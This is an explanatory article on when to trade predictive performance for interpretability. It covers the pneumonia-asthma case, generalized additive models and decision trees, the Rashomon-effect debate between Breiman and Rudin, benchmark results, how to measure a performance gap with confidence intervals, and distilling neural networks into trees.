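# Trading performance for interpretability: when to accept a weaker model that is easier to explain and verify

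## What is given up, and what is gained

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as a patient's chance of dying given their age and blood tests. The models that score best are often so large that nobody can follow how they reach their output. People can read and correct simpler models, and sometimes prove things about them, but these models may predict less well. People who build or approve predictive models therefore sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. The same choice arises with learned controllers, which choose actions instead of returning predictions. Researchers usually call this the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they disagree about how often the trade is necessary.

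### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example that recurs in this literature. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models had to estimate each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

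Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. On a second dataset their lead was only about 0.02. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the first dataset, the networks therefore put about 86 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, and logistic regression about 77.

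The project also tried a rule learner, a program that searches the data for if-then rules. It predicted less accurately than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients overall. A model fitted only to histories and outcomes cannot distinguish low-risk patients from high-risk patients whom doctors treated well.

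The pattern would have been dangerous in use, because the prediction was meant to decide who got a hospital bed. The model would have rated asthmatics as low risk, and the hospital would have sent home the kind of patient whom intensive care had been keeping alive. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this would also invalidate the model, since asthmatics would no longer get the care that had lowered their risk. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among the held-out patients had received the same intensive care. A model that treats asthma as protective should therefore get a higher AUC on the held-out patients.

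The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had found it too. They could have fixed this problem by retraining without the asthmatics, dropping asthma as an input, or relabeling the asthmatics in the data, but they could not find out what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to rate pregnancy as protective. So the team used logistic regression for patients and gave up the networks' higher AUC. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

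Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is the reason. In a conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the network of the 1990s had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, and that nobody knew because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. Although this is a belief rather than a measurement, it supports the original team's caution, since the one fault they knew about was probably not the only one.

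### Performance, interpretability and verification

Performance means a model's score on its task, such as AUC for a risk model or points won for a game-playing program. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) prefer the word to "accuracy" because accuracy is only one of several ways to score a model. The performance gap is the difference in score between the best available model and the simpler one that might replace it. For the pneumonia team, the gap was 0.09 on one dataset and about 0.02 on the other.

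The asthma pattern is a reason to interpret that number carefully. Setting the asthma weight to zero makes the model safer but would probably lower its AUC a little, because the pattern holds among the recorded patients. Part of a performance gap can therefore come from patterns that nobody should want to keep. Lipton argues more generally that people ask for interpretability when the score a model was trained to maximise does not match the consequences of using it.

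Interpretability is harder to define and measure than performance. An interpretable model is one whose own structure shows a person how it reaches its output. Its opposite is a black box, which *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines as a model whose calculations are either too complicated for a human to understand or proprietary. By this definition, even a short formula is a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Interpretability has no accepted unit, so anyone considering the trade has to weigh a measured difference in performance against a judgement about interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but used proxies such as the size of a tree instead of scoring interpretability itself.

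Verification proves mathematically that a model meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the samples that somebody tried. For logistic regression, some of these proofs are very short. One example is the property "asthma never lowers the predicted risk, all other inputs being equal". Adding asthma to a patient's record changes the model's weighted sum by the asthma weight, whatever the other inputs are, and a larger sum always means a higher probability. If the asthma weight is zero or positive, the property therefore holds for every patient.

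### Trees, scores, curves, networks and policies

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of threshold questions. In a tree for pneumonia, the first question might be whether the patient breathes more than 28 times a minute. If so, the next might be whether the patient is over 70. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction.

A points score is even simpler. The user looks up the points for each measurement, adds them and reads off a risk. *Predicting Mortality Risk in Viral and Unspecified Pneumonia* (2020) presents one called the PEER score, with a nomogram (a printed chart) for doing the sum by hand. On a test set of intensive-care patients, the PEER score had a concordance (a measure similar to AUC) of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the next-best risk score in the comparison.

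A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per input variable. For pneumonia it has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

where β₀ sets the baseline and training fits the shape of each curve f. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. This is the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues used, and its age curve gives an idea of what reading one is like. The curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. With a baseline risk of 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds, an 86-year-old for whom all the other curves contribute nothing comes out at −1.85, which is a risk of about 14%. A 40-year-old comes out at about 8%. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for ten pairs of variables, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. That version had an AUC of 0.857 on the second pneumonia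 dataset, above both logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest, a large collection of trees (0.846), so on these data the readable model cost little or nothing.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function, so every layer mixes the outputs of the one before. Its individual weights rarely correspond to anything a person could name. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) worked with a network that plays the Atari game Pong from screen images and wins all 21 points.

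That network is also a policy, a rule that maps each situation an agent can be in to an action. A policy can also be a decision tree. In cart-pole, a standard control problem, the policy reads the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole standing on it, then pushes the cart left or right. Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with three nodes, one question and an action for each of its two answers, keeps the pole up for the full run.

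### Three senses of "interpretable"

Lipton distinguishes three of the things people can mean when they call a model interpretable. The strictest, which Lipton calls simulatability, is that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in the model in reasonable time. A points score meets this standard. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that a very large number of simple rules is as hard for a person to follow as a complicated formula.

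A weaker requirement, which Lipton calls decomposability, is that a person can read the model's parts. Caruana and colleagues built a second GAM, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Nobody can take in the whole model, but each term is a graph, and a doctor can sort the terms by how much they add to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the four terms that added most all counted earlier hospital stays, including 19 admissions in the previous twelve months.

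Lipton gives two warnings about this sense. First, the inputs themselves must be meaningful, which rules out models built on heavily engineered variables. Second, a variable's weight depends on which other variables are in the model. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

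Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no such guarantee exists for deep networks. Later authors use the term differently. Billa and colleagues apply it to the route from input to output, so a method that copies the answer of the most similar past cases counts as transparent because its procedure is clear. It therefore helps to check which meaning an author intends. In the pneumonia case, being able to read one part of the model helped. Neither kind of algorithmic transparency would have helped much, since a proof that training had converged would have left the asthma weight just as negative.

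### Readable and verifiable models

A model can be simple enough to verify but still too large for a person to understand as a whole. In their Pong experiments, Bastani and colleagues produced a decision tree that plays from a handful of numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, and wins all 21 points, as the network does. The tree has 769 nodes, 385 of which are leaves. The trees in their size comparison were at most 16 levels deep, so a person could trace any single decision in 16 questions or fewer, but nobody can keep all 385 leaves in mind and describe how the tree plays.

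A solver can still prove facts about the tree without anyone understanding how it plays. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far the inputs can drift from a given game state before the tree picks a different action. An input reaches a particular leaf if it satisfies a short list of inequalities, one for each question on the path to that leaf. For every leaf with a different action, the solver computes the distance from the game state to the nearest input that reaches that leaf. The smallest of these distances is the answer, because every closer input provably gets the same action. The calculation took under three seconds per game state.

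A solver checks only the properties that somebody wrote down. In the pneumonia project, nobody thought to write down the dangerous property until they read the rule the model had learned. Verification suits a controller whose requirements engineers can state in advance, but reading the model is more useful when the worry is an unknown pattern in the data.

Reading a model shows what it computes, but not why the data look that way. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports a GAM for intensive-care patients in which AIDS lowers the predicted risk of death, and warns that no GAM is a causal model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject. Interpretability is enough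 to see the negative asthma weight, but explaining it took medical knowledge about intensive care.

Finding a fault in a model also doesn't settle how to repair it. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers edit a pneumonia GAM by hand. They remove the asthma effect and smooth the age curve between 81 and 87, because the predicted chance of death jumps by 4.89% from age 86 to 87. They call the asthma edit conservative, since one might argue that asthma should raise the risk.

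### Explanations after the fact

Another option is to keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. One common form for images is the saliency map, which marks the pixels whose change would most affect the answer. Another form fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. The advantage, as Lipton notes, is that nobody has to give up any predictive performance. Lipton adds that people are probably doing something similar when they explain their own decisions, since the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from the one that produced the decision.

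An explanation of a black-box model may not match what the model did. Lipton warns that moving one pixel may change a saliency map greatly, and that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) goes further and argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that the solution is to build models that are interpretable in the first place.

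Crook and colleagues think this objection is too sweeping. They say it may hold for methods that look only at inputs and outputs, but methods that use the network's internals can be faithful, and researchers can test whether they are. They cite a test of saliency methods by Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. They also argue that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault. That seems right, and a good tool might well have exposed the asthma pattern in the 1990s network. But the team's difficulty was with the patterns it had not thought of, and Crook and colleagues concede that a saliency map can leave out less important inputs, whereas people can inspect every weight in a logistic regression.

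### Where the simpler model comes from

Builders can train the simpler model directly on the data, as the pneumonia team did with logistic regression. Some algorithms use extra computation to keep the model small. Billa and colleagues tested one that searches for a provably optimal sparse tree, and it needed up to a hundred times the computing time of ordinary tree training.

They can also train a strong model first and then train a second one, the student, to reproduce its outputs. Bastani and colleagues used this method, called distillation, to get their Pong tree from a network. The idea is that networks often perform better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent an equally good answer, so a simple student may reach a solution it would not have found without the stronger model.

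Builders can also constrain the strong model while they train it. *Neural Additive Models* gives each input variable its own small network and adds up the outputs, so the result is a GAM whose curves come from networks. Other constraints apply to the model's behaviour, as when GAM software lets the builder require that a curve only rise. Such a constraint on asthma would have kept the pattern out of the pneumonia model from the start, if somebody had thought to impose it.

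## How large the loss is when a simple model is trained directly

The most straightforward way to get a simple model is to train one directly on the data. Researchers have disagreed since 2001 about how much this reduces performance. That year, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Breiman had worked on both CART, an algorithm that grows a single decision tree, and the random forest, which combines many trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

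Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the dilemma disappears for most tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient records) when the outcomes are noisy. She also recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scorecards at Fair Isaac, told Breiman at the time that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network. Breiman thought this result was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

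### Why noise makes room for simple models

Rudin's argument starts from an observation in Breiman's own paper. Many different models of the same data often have nearly the same error, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of all such models. For a class of models F whose best member is f*, and a small margin ε, it is

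R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

Breiman used the effect to argue against statisticians who treat one well-fitting model as a description of how nature works, since another model might fit equally well and describe nature differently. Rudin also concludes that if there are many good models, some are probably simple.

The argument depends on noise, meaning that the outcome is partly random even when all the inputs are known. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. According to Rudin, noise makes the measured error more variable, so flexible models do worse on new data than on their training data. Model builders respond by moving to a more restricted class, in which a larger fraction of models perform about equally well.

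Noise can also shrink a gap by reversing outcomes at random. Suppose a fixed rule determines every outcome, a complex model has learned the rule perfectly, and a simple model agrees with the rule in 95% of cases. Their accuracies are 100% and 95%. Now suppose chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, regardless of the inputs. The complex model is right about the other 70%. The simple model is right about 95% of those and 5% of the reversed ones, which comes to 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%. The gap has fallen from five points to two, although neither model has changed. With a margin of three points, the noise brings the simple model into the Rashomon set.

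If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a ball of models, meaning one model and every model within a distance δ of it. If every complex model also has a simple model within δ, then there is a simple model in the ball, and therefore in the Rashomon set. If the set contains several balls that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each. Rudin's example is a ball around a high-degree polynomial, which may include smoother polynomials of lower degree.

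Rudin states two conditions: there must be enough noise to produce a Rashomon effect, and the simple class must approximate the complex one well enough. Much of the result follows from the second condition, because if simple models can closely imitate complex ones, the gap will be small almost by definition. Noise makes this condition easier to meet, because a rougher imitation still falls within the margin.

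Some problems do not meet the approximation condition. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A GAM with one curve per input scores each case as f(A) + g(B). The two "yes" scores then have the same sum as the two "no" scores, so the "yes" cases cannot both score higher than both "no" cases. Adding a term for the pair fixes this, but a GAM with only pair terms would fail on a similar rule over three inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

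Rudin accepts that images and language are different. If a picture contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so there is little noise, and very complex networks dominate these fields. But the type of data doesn't fully determine how noisy a problem is. Predicting from a chest scan who will be back in hospital within a year is noisy, for example. A short formula over raw pixels is still unlikely to come close to a good network there, because the approximation condition fails. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, claims that even in computer vision researchers have made networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy. But those are still deep networks, whereas the models Rudin calls simple in the reply to Breiman fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

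### Linear models, greedy trees and optimised trees

Rudin does not see the trade-off that Breiman saw, and says he was probably thinking only of linear models and CART trees. A linear model that includes age has to change its score by the same amount for every year. The pneumonia GAM's age curve, which is flat until 50 and then climbs, is just as easy to read and fits better. In Rudin's experience, linear models are enough for extremely noisy problems, and most other noisy problems need somewhat more complexity, "but not much more".

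CART trees have a different weakness because the algorithm is greedy. At each step, it picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that point. It later prunes some branches, but it never revises its earlier questions or searches for the best tree as a whole. Newer algorithms search for the best whole tree, one that is both accurate and small. Rudin says they can now find such trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, which was not possible on the computers of 1984.

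The rule about A and B shows how a greedy tree can be less accurate than an optimised one. Suppose a third input, C, matches the outcome 60% of the time, and the tree can ask two questions per case. A greedy algorithm starts with C, because the outcome is "yes" half the time whether A is true or false, and the same goes for B. Asking about A or B next doesn't improve the predictions either, so the tree's accuracy stays at 60%. A search over whole trees finds the one that asks about A and then B, which is always right. A tree that starts with C would need a third level and seven questions in total to match it, compared with three for the optimised tree.

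On real data, optimisation has done more to shrink decision trees than to make them more accurate. Billa and colleagues compared greedy trees of up to six levels with trees from GOSDT, an optimising algorithm, on 79 classification datasets. The GOSDT trees had far fewer nodes, but the greedy trees scored slightly better. One possible reason is that GOSDT works on yes/no inputs, so somebody must first choose thresholds for each numeric variable, whereas a greedy algorithm finds its own. They also found that GOSDT was unusually sensitive to imbalance between the two classes. GOSDT takes much longer to train, which matters little for a model that a hospital trains once a year but could matter a lot for one retrained every hour.

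### What benchmark comparisons have found

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early result by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining 10% can matter. If predictive power means the AUC above the 0.5 of random guessing, logistic regression had 75% of the neural networks' power on the first pneumonia dataset (0.27 out of 0.36) and 96% of the best GAM's power on the second.

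In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, with 68,500 model runs in total, and inspected the GAMs' plots for readability. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This contradicts Breiman's claim as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out a gap on a particular dataset, and twenty datasets is a small sample.

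Billa and colleagues tested far more datasets but compared their interpretable methods only with each other, so their results don't include a performance gap in the sense used here. They do show how much the choice of interpretable model matters. For regression, where the model predicts a number, the best method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close behind, and the linear models were near the bottom. A builder who tries only linear regression could therefore measure a large gap and wrongly blame it on interpretability.

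For classification, the EBM had only a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Billa and colleagues also tried to use properties of a dataset, such as its size and how linear it was, to predict how well the methods would do on it. These properties explained 64% of the variation in average performance between datasets for regression, but only 28% for classification. They had almost no success predicting which of two classifiers would do better on a given dataset. So for a problem like pneumonia risk, there is no reliable way to tell in advance which readable model will work best.

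INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports on a study by Sofie Goethals and colleagues that compared interpretable models with black boxes. It says an interpretable model could replace the black box without sacrificing accuracy on "almost 70 percent" of nearly 100 datasets. The study's own figures appear to show the opposite. The best black box scored higher than the best interpretable model on 68.89% of its 90 datasets. The article may count very small losses as no loss, or it may have reversed the figure. The black boxes' lead was small on most datasets and very large on a few.

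That study's design somewhat favours the black boxes. Goethals and colleagues limited the interpretable models to seven elements, such as seven rules or seven coefficients, and included no GAMs or optimised trees. They also picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test set, and luck would help a black box more often because there were more of them to pick from. Still, the pattern of gaps they found fits Rudin's conditions well. The gap tended to be larger when a straight boundary could not separate the two classes, and smaller when more of the data was noise.

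Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found a trade-off among interpretable models. They predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. They ranked the models by interpretability, first by type, following earlier literature, and then by number of parameters. Among the interpretable models, the less interpretable ones predicted better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Each step down the ranking was associated with an increase of about 0.004 in R², the share of variation that a model explains. Among the black boxes the correlation was −0.05, so giving up more interpretability brought no gain.

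Some models in that comparison were deliberately very small or very large, which could have produced the pattern. But when Obster and colleagues kept only the tuned models, the correlation was 0.38 for the interpretable models and 0.2 for the black boxes. This result conflicts with Rudin less than it first seems, since Rudin also expects a GAM to beat a linear model, but it is evidence against the idea that the most readable model is usually as good as any other.

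### Interpretable models against the current leaders

Newer models now outperform black boxes such as the random forests that Goethals and colleagues tested. A performance gap is measured against the best available model, so it can grow even if the simple model stays the same. The models that currently perform best on tabular data are foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables. They take a user's training data as part of their input and make predictions without further training.

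Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built the main leaderboard for such models, *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. In their first results, boosted trees (many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it) were still strong. Neural networks matched them when given enough time for tuning and averaging, and foundation models did best on small datasets. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the benchmark still includes logistic regression and the EBM.

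TabArena ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of the TabPFN foundation models, put the strongest version of TabPFN-3 more than 200 points ahead of every model outside the TabPFN family, including the EBM. That version should therefore beat the EBM at least three times out of four. The developers' next report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, rates the standard version of the new model at 1,866 points and the standard version of TabPFN-3 at 1,631, so the new model should beat the old one about 79% of the time.

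These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems. The statement now looks wrong about which model wins on tabular data, but it may still be right about the size of the gap, because Elo ratings count only wins. On a task with two possible outcomes, the model with the higher AUC wins, whether it leads by 0.001 or 0.1. A hospital can use a leaderboard like this to choose a black box for comparison, but not to estimate how much AUC it would lose by choosing a GAM.

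Erickson and colleagues found that models generally score best when several tuned versions are averaged. A black box is unreadable with or without averaging, but a person who wants to understand an average of twenty decision trees has to read all twenty. A fair comparison is therefore between the best black box, averaged or not, and the single readable model that people would actually use.

### Measuring the gap on one's own data

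Published benchmarks can't give the performance gap for a particular problem, so builders have to measure it themselves. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, using GAMs as a gradual step towards more complex models, and comparing performance carefully along the way. If most of the improvement comes from replacing a linear model with a GAM, there may be little reason to go further.

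A fair comparison requires equal effort in tuning the simple and complex models. Erickson and colleagues tried one default setting and 200 random ones for nearly every model they could tune, and checked each setting with the same eight-fold cross-validation. Unequal tuning may explain conflicting results for IGANN, a GAM based on neural networks. Its developers had reported that it could outperform the EBM, but Billa and colleagues found that the EBM was often stronger. They think the results differed because the earlier study had set the EBM's number of interaction terms to zero. Comparing a carefully tuned network with a default decision tree, or the reverse, is unfair for the same reason.

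Both models should also start from the same features and cases. If the network gets 300 features and the points score gets eight that a doctor chose from memory, the gap in performance reflects the choice of features as well as the type of model. The points score can still end up using only eight, as long as its training algorithm could choose from all 300. If somebody creates a new feature that helps the simple model, such as the ratio of two blood tests, the network should get it too.

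The test data should come from a later period than the training data, because people will use the model on data newer than what it was trained on. A hospital with six years of records could train on the first four, tune on the fifth and test once on the sixth. Most benchmarks don't work this way. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets in which time matters, and Obster and colleagues drew their test days at random from the same years as their training days. The choice of test data can affect how models rank. When Billa and colleagues deliberately made the test data differ from the training data, the best regression methods still ranked highest, but decision trees and polynomial regression fell.

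Before estimating the loss, it also helps to show the simple model to people who know the subject. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but the power engineers could read the logistic regression models. Their comments helped Rudin's team fix the dataset and redefine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. Benchmarks on fixed datasets don't measure this benefit. Builders should retrain both models after any such repair to keep the comparison fair.

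### When a gap of 0.01 could be zero

Any gap measured on a limited number of cases is uncertain. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 2,000 pneumonia patients, 200 of whom died. The boosted trees have an AUC of 0.86 and the GAM has 0.85. A standard approximation gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.017, which is larger than the 0.01 gap.

That comparison is too pessimistic, however, because both models scored the same patients. If the sample happens to contain many unusual cases, both AUCs will tend to be low. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

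√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two AUCs, and r is the correlation between the AUCs. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.011. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −0.011 to +0.031. Without the correlation term, it would run from about −0.04 to +0.06.

Nobody knows r in advance, but a method called the bootstrap can estimate the interval without it. A computer draws 2,000 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs for that draw and subtracts one from the other. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Both models must be scored on the same draw each time, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

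The interval in this example includes zero, so the hospital can't tell whether the boosted trees are better. It also hasn't shown that the GAM is as good, because the data are compatible with a loss of 0.03, which could matter. It helps to decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable. The GAM passes if the limit is 0.04, because the whole interval is below it, but the hospital needs more data if the limit is 0.02. To distinguish an observed gap of 0.01 from zero, with the same death rate and correlation, the hospital would need roughly 9,000 patients, about 900 of whom had died. A gap of 0.09, like the one on the first pneumonia dataset, would be clear even with 2,000 patients.

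If the measured gap is clearly too large, the hospital has other options. One is to train the simple model on the outputs of a black-box model, which sometimes narrows the gap.

The overall gap can also hide differences between groups of patients, so builders should calculate it separately for each group that matters. The gap is hard to measure in small groups. If 150 of the 2,000 patients have asthma and 10 of those 150 died, the 95% interval for each model's AUC among asthmatics extends about 0.15 in each direction, so the test can detect a very large loss but not a modest one.

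AUC within a group also misses errors that shift every score in the group by the same amount. In a logistic regression, the asthma weight moves all asthmatics' scores equally, so changing it affects neither their order nor the AUC among them. Builders should also compare the predicted death rate in each group with the recorded one. This catches many such errors, but it would not have caught the asthma pattern, because the recorded death rate among asthmatics really was low.

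## Distilling a black-box classifier into a simple one

If a GAM or small tree trained directly on the data performs too poorly, builders can try distillation, in which the simple model (the student) learns to imitate a black-box model (the teacher). *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) used this method to turn neural networks into decision trees with at most fifteen questions. On all four test problems, the trees from its program, TREPAN, were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data.

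The student does better because the network's labels are easier to learn from and there are more of them, even though the network learned from the same data and its outputs contain no new facts about the world.

### Why a teacher can help

A recorded outcome is only a yes or a no, so two pneumonia patients who both survived get the same label, even if one was never in danger and the other nearly died. A teacher model might estimate their risks of death at 2% and 45%. These probabilities, called soft labels, give the student model information about each patient that it could otherwise get only by comparing many similar patients.

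A teacher can also label new inputs. This matters most for trees, because each split leaves less data for the splits below it. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, note that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the tree's depth. For example, eight levels of even splits divide 2,000 patients among 256 leaves, or about eight patients per leaf. The hospital can't produce thousands more patients with known outcomes, but it can use the teacher to label records with unknown outcomes, or invented records.

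Finally, a teacher can smooth out noise. Suppose ten patients reach a leaf, each with a true 20% risk of death. There is an 11% chance that none of them die, in which case a tree trained on the outcomes would estimate the risk as zero. The teacher's estimates draw on the whole training set, so their average over the ten patients should vary less than the observed death rate. But if the teacher wrongly estimates the risk at 35%, the student will too.

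*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) also gives a computational reason for distillation. Finding a good tree from data is a hard search problem, and the paper presents an algorithm that distils a network into a tree faster than the best known algorithms can learn one from data or queries. The algorithm needs access to the network's internals and assumes that the network already encodes the tree's paths in a simple linear form, which may not be true of an ordinary network.

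A student can't learn a rule that its model class can't represent, however good the teacher's labels are. For example, a GAM with one curve per input can't learn "exactly one of A and B". Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, likewise note that a single linear student can't match a flexible teacher when the outcome depends on the inputs in a highly nonlinear way. Good labels also don't prevent the mistakes of greedy tree-building. In the earlier example with the misleading input C, a greedy algorithm would still split on C first, even if the teacher labelled every case perfectly.

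### The procedure

The builder first chooses the type of student and limits its size, since the most faithful student would often be too large to read. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to fifteen internal nodes, but each node could apply a more complex test than usual, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

The next step is to collect inputs. Real records are the safest choice, and they don't need known outcomes. If there are too few, a program can generate more. TREPAN picks a value for each feature separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead fits a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features.

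The teacher then labels the inputs. When it labels records it was trained on, its outputs may follow the recorded outcomes too closely, including their noise. Craig and colleagues avoid this by labelling each training record with a version of the teacher fitted without that record.

Fitting the student is much like fitting any other model, except that the builder can get more labels on demand. Before TREPAN chooses a question for a node, it generates inputs that meet the conditions on the path to that node and has the network classify them. It uses at least 1,000 cases per question, so the lowest questions are based on as much data as the first. Bastani, Kim and Bastani also sample inside each node. An earlier method, born-again trees, generated inputs from the whole population and discarded those that didn't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, collecting 1,000 usable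 cases takes about a million draws.

TREPAN also has to decide which leaf to split next. It picks the one with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. A leaf with a reach of 30% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.03. A leaf with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.025, so it has to wait, even though the tree does no better than a coin toss there. If the tree reaches its size limit first, that leaf stays as it is.

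Many builders then prune the tree, merging branches that make little difference on held-out cases. TREPAN relies on its stopping rules instead. The builder should prune using real outcomes if the student will replace the teacher, and using the teacher's outputs if the student will explain it.

The last step is to test the student on real cases that neither model has seen. The builder measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes, and fidelity as the share of cases where the student's output matches the teacher's. To tell whether distillation helped, the builder also needs to test a model of the same type and size as the student, trained directly on the data.

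### How much students have gained

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm for training trees directly. Their test results, in percent, were:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene reading starts) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
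| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

Distillation closed 80% of the gap between C4.5 and the network on heart disease, but only 29% on protein-coding DNA. Craven and Shavlik also trained trees directly on the data using the same type of question as TREPAN. Those trees were less accurate than TREPAN's on every task, so TREPAN's richer questions don't explain the gains, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. TREPAN's trees also had fewer nodes, averaging 10 internal nodes for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5.

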